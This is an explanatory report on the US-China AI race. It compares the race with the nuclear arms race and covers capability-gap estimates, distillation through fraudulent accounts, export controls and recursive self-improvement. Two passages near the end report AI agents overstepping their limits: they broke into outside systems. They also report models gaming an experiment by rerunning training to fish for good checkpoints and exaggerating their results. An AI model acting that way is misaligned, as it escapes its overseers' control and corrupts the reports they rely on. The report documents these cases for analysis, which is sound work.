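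Whether the gap was nine months depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The American device of 1952 was the size of a small building, and no plane could have carried it. The Soviet device of 1953 could fit in a bomber, but it was far less powerful and got most of its energy from splitting atoms. The United States tested hydrogen bombs that planes could carry in the spring of 1954. The Soviets did not test a bomb that worked on the same principle as the American ones until November 1955, so they were three years behind on the strictest definition. They were briefly ahead if the weapon only had to be one a bomber could deliver. The milestone was therefore hard to define even for nuclear weapons, although physicists could measure the explosions.

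Hydrogen bombs made the earlier American lead look small, because the American monopoly of the 1940s had been in a weapon that was becoming obsolete. Between 1953 and 1955, the number of American warheads roughly doubled, but their combined explosive power rose about 40-fold, from 73 megatons to 2,880, according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) says the Soviet Union also eventually matched every American advance in making warheads smaller, planes and missiles longer-range, and missiles more accurate. The United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it, he says. In 1950, Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who had helped draft the American plan for international control, called the belief in security through technical superiority "a most deadly illusion."

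With no end point to the arms race, the military had trouble saying how many weapons would be enough. In 1956 and 1957 Lieutenant General James Gavin told Congress that the Army needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. The head of the Air Force's bomber command suggested that Kennedy buy 10,000 Minuteman missiles. Norris thinks all such numbers, large or small, were arbitrary, and blames rivalry among the armed services for many of them. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads.

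By then the number of warheads mattered less than whether they could survive an attack. Both countries were putting missiles in underground silos and in submarines, which are very hard to find. This gave each a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. In 1965 the United States had about five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but its president still couldn't have started a nuclear war without expecting to lose American cities.

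In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements to limit long-range missiles and missile defenses. By September 2023 the American stockpile had fallen to 3,748 warheads, 88 percent below its peak, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The competition never quite ended, but for long periods it became much less urgent because both sides had enough weapons to deter the other and being ahead was no longer much of an advantage.

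### Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the US-China commission called for a crash program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which grew partly out of the Manhattan Project, to start the Genesis Mission. His order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission is meant to use AI and the government's scientific data to speed up research in fields such as energy and biotechnology. Unlike the commission's proposal, the order doesn't make AGI the goal.

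Others have used the name for nearly the opposite purpose. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 *Politico* article by Samuel Hammond that called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government can get a difficult technology quickly by concentrating money and talented people on it, but it gives little reason to think that getting the technology first settles the competition. A program that copied its success exactly would give the United States AGI a few years before China, followed by a long and expensive competition over better versions. The United States might well prefer that to being second. But the commission would need another argument to show that a head start in AGI would last longer than the head start in atomic bombs did.

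A Manhattan Project for AI would also be harder to keep secret. The US government owned the bomb and decided who could know about it, but Soviet spies still got the design. AI models sit in private companies' networked data centers, which Arbel and Tokson consider less secure than classified government sites.

It would also be harder for a rival to tell that someone had succeeded with AI than with the bomb. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, whereas AI improves by degrees. An explosion is also difficult to hide. The Soviets wanted to keep their first test secret so that the Americans wouldn't speed up, but on September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive traces on its filters. Burr reports that this was the detection system's 112th alert, and that natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. Within three weeks scientists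 had worked out that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb, and roughly when. An AI company that reached an equivalent milestone inside a data center would leave no such traces in the air. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could easily disagree about which was stronger.

These differences make a clear finish line less likely for AI than it was for the bomb. But AI, unlike the bomb, may be able to help design better AI. If it can do most of that work, the leading country could use its lead to move further ahead in a way that the United States couldn't between 1945 and 1949. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, but people had to design both. The Americans who had the atomic bomb in 1945 still had to work out the next weapon themselves, about as fast as physicists in Moscow could work it out or steal it.

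## How far ahead is either country, and how long do leads last?

The best American models were about four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones on most broad tests in 2026. That lead is much shorter than the four-year American monopoly on atomic weapons. The American lead in chips is far larger and harder to match, while China is ahead in industrial robots and electricity.

### The gap between the best models

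Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the gap between the two countries as the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI reports that since 2023 this gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14, and that every model at the frontier has been American. The scores are rough, however. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored about 145, with a margin of error from 140 to 153, a range equal to about a year of progress at the American frontier.

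The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's method assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results.

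DeepSeek's own figures imply a gap of only two months, because DeepSeek chose different tests. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two with unpublished questions, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. That makes its estimate more trustworthy, although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls.

The gap was smaller by summer. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on June 16. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

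Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed on July 16, and some people concluded that China had caught up, including Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in tests by the evaluator Arena. It also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking and cost 40 percent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reports that another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol higher.

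Others thought Kimi K3 was further behind. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the gap at four months or more, with six as his best guess. He thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use, and pointed out that Moonshot reported all its scores at maximum effort.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure the lead. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model usually scores somewhere between two American ones. An analyst can measure from the American model scoring just below it, from the one just above it, or by fitting smooth lines to both countries' results, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

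The size of the gap depends heavily on how we measure it, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. R1 scored about 139 on Epoch's index in January 2025. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 in September 2024, and the full o1 had scored 143 in December. R1 was four months behind if we measure from o1-mini, one month behind if we measure from o1, and about three months behind if we draw a straight line between them. Similarly, the gap for Kimi K3 is a matter of weeks if we measure from Fable 5, which came out in June 2026 and was the first American model clearly better than K3.

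Some organizations give the gap as a percentage instead. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to an April summary by Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), published by the state-run newspaper, put the gap at about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower.

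These percentages depend heavily on how hard the tests are. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both got 96 percent on problems from a Princeton mathematics competition. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 got 78 percent and DeepSeek got 44. An index made of easy tests will show near parity even if the models differ widely on harder ones.

The gap seems to be narrowing, but its size is less clear. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were six to ten months behind closed ones at the start of 2025, and later put the gap at four to seven months, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. These estimates don't compare China with the United States, but CAISI thought the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in the world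 when it came out.

All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers can test. Anthropic says Chinese labs also seem to be keeping their best models to themselves more often.

### Chips, money, robots and electricity

The United States has its largest lead in chips. According to an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's product plans cited in Anthropic's May 2026 paper, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study cited in the paper estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

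The 4 percent is a forecast and compares only two companies. It leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and, on the American side, Google and Amazon, which make their own chips. It also measures Huawei's production rather than the compute Chinese labs can use, which includes Nvidia chips they have been renting in foreign data centers. The gap in usable compute is probably smaller than 25 to 1, though still very large.

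In Caixin's summary of the AI Index, the United States also leads in private investment, at $285.9 billion, and in the number of notable models, with 50 to China's 30. China leads in robots and has 41 percent of the top research papers. Private investment understates China's spending because it leaves out the tens of billions of dollars the state has put into chips and AI.

Anthropic acknowledges that China has abundant, cheap energy. In 2024, China added generating capacity equal to roughly a third of the American grid's. Arbel and Tokson overstate this when they write that it added more than the entire American grid has. A third is still a remarkable amount to add in one year, and it would help China if power became scarcer than chips.

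It is harder to say who is ahead in adoption. Beijing's goals of 70 and 90 percent don't measure current use. Abroad, Chinese models do better in the token rankings and American ones in chatbot use. Fortune (2026) described users around the world getting used to Chinese models that were competitive in capability and far cheaper, but Anthropic says companies still use China's open models less than closed frontier ones.

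| Measure | Leader | Evidence | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall model capability | United States | 8 months ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, 6 ahead of GLM-5.2 | April and June 2026 | CAISI |
| Front-end coding | China | Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Axios |
| Open models | China | GLM-5.2 probably the best at release | June 2026 | CAISI |
| Chip output | United States | Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia | Forecast for 2026 | Anthropic |
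| Private AI investment | United States | $285.9 billion | 2026 index | Caixin Global |
| Top research papers | China | 41 percent of the total | 2026 index | Caixin Global |
| Industrial robots | China | First in Stanford's index | 2026 index | Caixin Global |
| Electricity | China | Abundant and cheap | May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Adoption | Unclear | Depends on what is counted | 2026 | |

### How a lead shrinks

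Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge is "leaky", so a company that pulls ahead also helps its rivals catch up. Some of this help is voluntary. In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google.

Companies also give away finished models. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on top of Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to use. Meta then reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had made R1, so the help goes in both directions.

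Rivals can learn what an AI company knows by hiring its researchers or by spying on it. Arbel and Tokson report at least one known breach of a major AI company in which someone stole proprietary data, and they suspect that others have gone unnoticed. Stealing a finished model's files would save a rival the entire cost of training it.

A developer can distill a model without breaking into anyone's computer systems. It sends thousands or millions of prompts to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers and trains its own "student" model to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, and the developer can use those grades as rewards in further training.

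Improving a model with another model's answers doesn't always take much data. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one project that Reuters found when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and put together 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used the examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

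Companies have done the same on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic blocked an account, a new one replaced it.

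The labs mainly wanted Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A lead can start shrinking within a day of a release. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model.

The practice continued after Anthropic's report in February. Anthropic later told senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware.

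Nobody has established how much of China's progress is due to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, and said that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Counting exchanges doesn't settle the question. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, yet CAISI called the company's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested up to May.

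Distillation is also better for following than for leading. A student model can't be trained on a teacher model that hasn't been built yet, and it doesn't gain all of the teacher's abilities. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

### From o1 to R1

Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that a method works in order to catch up. Before OpenAI's o1, language models normally started answering immediately. Researchers had long suspected that a model would do better if it used more compute to work through a problem first, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether this would work at a large scale.

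OpenAI's first o1 models showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason before answering works, though the company didn't publish its method. A lab that had divided its researchers among several uncertain ideas could now put them all on this one. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

Arbel and Tokson think o1 also changed what labs needed to compete. Until then, the American lead came largely from having more chips, data and money for training. Reasoning models made clever algorithms more important, and Chinese labs could compete on those with fewer chips.

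On Epoch's index, though, R1 beat o1-mini but scored a few points below the full o1. By the time DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, OpenAI had already released the stronger o3. Knowing that reasoning models worked saved DeepSeek a lot of time but didn't put it ahead of OpenAI.

A constant lag would weaken the claim that racing ahead mostly helps the other side. If Chinese labs match every American advance about six months later, faster American progress speeds China up but doesn't let it overtake. It may even leave China further behind in capabilities, because models improve more in six months when progress is faster.

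### Leads that lasted for decades

Some technological leads have lasted much longer, including two that Arbel and Tokson name, extreme-ultraviolet lithography and stealth aircraft. Extreme-ultraviolet machines use very short-wavelength light to print the tiny patterns on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. Anthropic argues that without them, Chinese chipmakers can't make enough good chips to challenge the United States and its allies.

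The United States had a stealth fighter in service in 1983. China's first, the J-20, entered service in 2017.

These leads didn't depend mainly on secrecy. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev openly published mathematics that later helped American engineers design the first stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union didn't build the aircraft, even though it had the theory first.

Arbel and Tokson credit industrial capacity, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn on the job and can't fully write down. An engineer can take apart a lithography machine and still not know how to polish its mirrors accurately enough. A rival also has to recreate a network of specialist suppliers, each with its own tacit knowledge.

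An AI model has few of these protections. It is a set of files, and anyone who gets the files and enough chips can run a perfect copy. A rival without them can still question the model through its public service as often as it likes and learn from the answers. But the chips used to train the model are made in factories that are hard to copy. The United States and its allies therefore have a lasting lead in chips but a short one in the models trained on them.

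### Will more chips produce a longer lead?

Anthropic argues that the lead in equipment will eventually become a lead in models, because more compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms. Arbel and Tokson expect the scarcity of chips to push Chinese labs toward efficiency. Anthropic replies that efficient algorithms multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, so the side with more chips gains more from each improvement. It also quotes Chinese executives who call the chip shortage their main constraint. Anthropic has a motive to make this case, since it competes with these labs and would benefit if they had fewer chips, but the executives had no such motive.

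But the lead in models hasn't grown so far, even though the export controls are four years old. Measured in months, it seems to have shrunk since the start of 2025. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented foreign chips and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the case for the controls hard to test, because a growing lead would count as evidence that they work and a shrinking one as evidence that someone is getting around them.

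Events in November 2026 are a better test. On November 19, a new American rule began requiring licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in foreign data centers. American labs had meanwhile become better at stopping distillation. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers), that month. It missed the date partly because of the American labs' safeguards against distillation, and the new rule could delay the release until 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

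Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases and expects to go 12 or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Suppose each new Moonshot model starts out four months behind the American frontier. With a release every six months, it would be ten months behind just before its successor arrived, and seven behind on average. With a release every 12 months, it would be 16 months behind by the end and ten on average. The average lag would grow by about three months, which is significant, but it would still be short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Moonshot's models might also start further behind if it had less compute to train them.

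Z.ai has already responded by making its models more efficient. GLM-5.4, released on November 23, has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says it performs like a model three or four times as large. If Chinese labs are still only six months behind at the end of 2027, even with foreign data centers closed to them and distillation under control, Anthropic's argument will look much weaker. If they are 18 months behind, the controls will deserve much of the credit.

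### Can the first company lock in its customers?

A short technical lead could still decide the market if the first company gained customers who couldn't leave. Network effects gave Facebook such customers, but Furman finds few network effects in AI. So do Arbel and Tokson, who cite a senior Google engineer's memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI."

Open models make it even harder to lock customers in. A company that downloads Kimi K3 can run it on its own computers, modify it and keep using it if Moonshot goes bankrupt. Buyers also care about price, speed and reliability, so a lab with the second-best model can still win customers. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost with that of the most cost-competitive comparable American model on seven tests. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five, but cost 41 percent more on one.

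Customers can't always switch suppliers easily, however. If companies use Chinese open models less than price and quality would suggest, something must be holding them back, perhaps security worries or the trouble of changing a system that already works. AI assistants that remember years of someone's work could make switching even harder. These obstacles protect whichever supplier a customer already has, including Chinese ones, so they would be more likely to divide the world market than to leave all of it with whichever company was first.

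### What a few months are worth

The same delay in months means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Epoch AI found that since the first reasoning models, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A country 7 points behind would be 14 months behind at the slower rate but only six months behind at the faster one. China could therefore halve its delay without getting any closer in capability. Mowshowitz says "the months are denser now" in making the same point about Kimi K3.

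On the scale CAISI uses to score models, every 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

The clearest example comes from cyberattacks. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, asked Kimi K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any code on the victim's machine. The leading models built one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 built none, according to the agencies' *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mowshowitz's guess of six months might be right for Kimi K3 as a whole, but in July, someone could get that kind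 of attack from an American model and not from a Chinese one.

The agencies also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got through the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. That difference matters less, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. (The simulated network had no defenders to notice the failed attempts, so real ones would be harder.)

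A country can also make good use of a months-long lead. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in Firefox in one month than it did in all of 2025. Those bugs will already be fixed when a Chinese model becomes able to find them.

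## Could AI that improves itself make a lead permanent?

AI that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, which is the best reason to think the race has an end point. But the lead would be permanent only if something kept the second country from going through the same process a few months later, or from gaining as much from it.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research even better. The term covers everything from AI that helps human researchers with their code to AI that runs the whole process alone.

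### From Good to Aschenbrenner

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines" (recounted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom applied Good's idea of an intelligence explosion to a race between rival projects. If the leading project goes from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in days or weeks, it will probably finish before anyone else has started, and it could then gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the process takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at once. The outcome therefore depends on how long the explosion lasts compared with the lead. The best Chinese models were about four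 to eight months behind in 2026. A month-long explosion would end before China could begin its own, but a ten-year one would give China plenty of time to join in.

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to the United States and China in 2024. He expected companies to automate AI research within a few years and then run enough copies of the automated researcher to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He thought this would lead to superintelligence, which would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum). He wanted the United States to build it first and to guard its labs much better against spies, since a stolen model could wipe out the lead.

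Since then, researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have worked out several versions of the feedback loop, in which AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or help build more chip factories. Rendall and colleagues quote two of these researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely", a tenfold speed-up, if nobody agrees to slow down. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These are guesses about something that has never happened, but the survey suggests that expecting a tenfold speed-up is not a fringe view.

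### When does self-improvement speed up?

Better AI does research faster, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. The returns parameter shows which effect is stronger. It is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (Efficiency here means how much research AI can do with a given number of chips.)

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, research goes twice as fast. If the returns parameter is 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, so every doubling takes the same time. If the parameter is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much work, so doublings come faster and faster. If it is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so progress slows down.

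If the first doubling takes a year, the next three go like this:

| Returns parameter | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

By the third doubling, a rival following the same path six months later would be a full doubling of efficiency behind if the parameter is 2, half a doubling behind if it is 1, and only about an eighth of a doubling behind if it is 0.5. The efficiency gap grows over time if the parameter is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

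Ord gets the same threshold from a formula that economists use for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which technology, A, improves. L is the amount of research labor and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find.

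With human researchers, L grows slowly. But if A is the efficiency of AI and AI does the research, then L equals C × A, where C is the amount of compute. With that substitution, the formula contains A to the power 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when this exponent is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the returns parameter, λ/β, is above 1. Tom Davidson of Forethought and three co-authors used a model of this kind in a 2026 paper.

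Ord points out an important gap in the model. It describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, but a vast number of AI researchers might still be bad at some things. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord thinks progress might stall where there is no such check, even with unlimited compute. But the model also leaves out research AI could do to make itself more intelligent, so it may understate what is possible.

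Nobody knows whether the returns parameter is above or below 1. Ord warns that measurements of AI progress are so rough that if the true value is near 1, it will be extremely hard to tell which side it is on. The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure progress. For example, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent.

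### Why it can't speed up forever

If the parameter is above 1, AI's efficiency in the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out an example in 1985. If AI researchers took two years to double the speed of computers, the faster computers would let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Computers would become infinitely fast after four years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen, but people who use these models think AI could follow the early part of such a curve.

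Ord adds an analysis of the generation time, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. He proves that AI can become infinitely capable in a finite time only if the generation time falls quickly toward zero. If every round takes at least a week, only finitely many rounds fit into a year, so AI can't become infinitely capable in that year however much each round adds, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

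A few self-improvement loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it. But Ord expects these to stop producing gains quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Finding a better way to train a new model takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print advanced chips could take decades.

He therefore thinks an explosion would plausibly go through phases. Progress would start at human speed and accelerate as AI took over the research. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, it would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off. The training data or the type of algorithm might set that ceiling, far below the limits set by physics.

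If self-improving AI eventually hit a ceiling, the second country could catch up, provided both countries had the same ceiling. Ord raises the possibility that intelligence explosions end at different levels. If the ceiling depended on how many chips a country had, US AI could level off above China's and stay there for as long as the United States had more chips.

Safety testing also lengthens each round. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training, on its latest models for two weeks after its agents had broken into outside systems, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). If research were going ten times as fast, a two-week pause would mean losing about five months of progress at today's pace, so a leader that feared its rival would find it much harder to stop and check its work.

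### What a six-month lead turns into

Suppose the United States automates AI research six months before China does, and that this makes its progress ten times as fast. By the time China reaches the same point, the United States has made progress that would have taken 60 months at the old rate. Its six-month lead has become a five-year lead, even without runaway growth. For comparison, ChatGPT did not exist in December 2021, five years before the end of 2026.

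How the gap changes after the United States automates its AI research depends on China. The table shows the gap from that day on, measured in months of progress at the rate before automation.

| What China does | Day 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never automates research | 6 | 60 | 114 | 168 |
| Speeds up tenfold at month 6 | 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Speeds up only fivefold at month 6 | 6 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
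| Speeds up tenfold, but progress stops 100 months past the starting point | 6 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Steals the American model at month 6 and uses it equally well | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If China speeds up equally, the gap stops growing but doesn't close. China is still six calendar months behind, as it was at the start, so it can do in month 18 everything the United States can do in month 12. The United States is five years of progress ahead, but it made all of that progress in the last six months.

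If both countries face the same ceiling, the United States reaches it in month 10 and China in month 16, which ends the lead. China could catch up sooner by copying American models. If it stole a model that was one month out of date, it would be behind by only ten months of progress at the old rate. Distillation would help less than it does now, because a company might keep its automated researcher for its own use, leaving Chinese labs with no answers to train on.

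Arbel and Tokson call recursive self-improvement (RSI) a potential case for a durable lead, but they expect rivals to catch up "the moment their systems enter the RSI cycle" unless the returns are exponential. But when a rival enters the cycle with the same speed-up, the gap only stops widening. The rival would catch up if progress faded after the leader's first few gains, and Arbel and Tokson have reasons to think it would. Diminishing returns are normal in technology, and AI models have tended to improve by roughly equal steps each time compute is multiplied by the same factor. Still, a 60-month gap can open without exponential returns.

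The example favors the leader in one way, by assuming that the speed-up happens overnight. If AI took over research gradually over several years, China would be speeding up for most of that time too, and the gap would be smaller when the United States completed the shift. It would also be hard to say exactly when anyone had completed it.

### Has self-improvement begun?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He sees results that outsiders don't, but he also runs a company that sells AI for this kind of work.

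OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reported that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. Running time doesn't measure research speed, because an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful, and OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

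Agents are needing less help, however. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often they finished without any:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Agents' success rate also varied by type of work, at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still considered humans "central to AI development".

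METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from late November that measured speed more directly. People spent eight hours making a training script run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain between models Anthropic released about four months apart, but the task was narrow and had an obvious measure of success. Even if Fable 5 sped up all AI research that much, a six-month lead would be worth only about 11 months of progress at the earlier rate.

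In October, Epoch AI ran a harder test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method that could match a recent human one, in which an AI teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper describing that method and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours of processor time and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and analyze the results.

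GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. On a generous reading it achieved 35 percent, but Sol's method made training much slower and seems to have been copied from earlier techniques. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also exaggerated. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If people have to check every result for this, they can't leave AI to improve itself at machine speed.

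Epoch AI then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, apparently by reconstructing part of the human method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up. Neither matched the original, which suggests that AI still has difficulty carrying out a good idea even when it doesn't have to come up with one.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, reports a similar result. Its researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made little headway on the questions. The people who wrote the unpublished papers graded the agents' work and rejected both submissions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about the study in their newsletter, AI as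 Normal Technology, the researchers say most tests of AI's research ability cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers, so high scores can mislead.

These results fit together fairly well if AI is good at making a known thing run faster and much less good at working out what to try next, as it seems to be. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives examples of both. In October 2024, human researchers in a public contest to train a small language model invented a method called Muon, which cut the training time by 21 percent. In January 2026, an AI method beat the best human versions of a program used in the protein-folding system AlphaFold by more than 15 percent. Expert engineers found its strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

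The negative results may soon be out of date. Epoch AI's two tests cover a single invention, both companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But Google says in the model card for its current model, Gemini 4 Argon, that the model has reached neither of the company's two warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30 percent.

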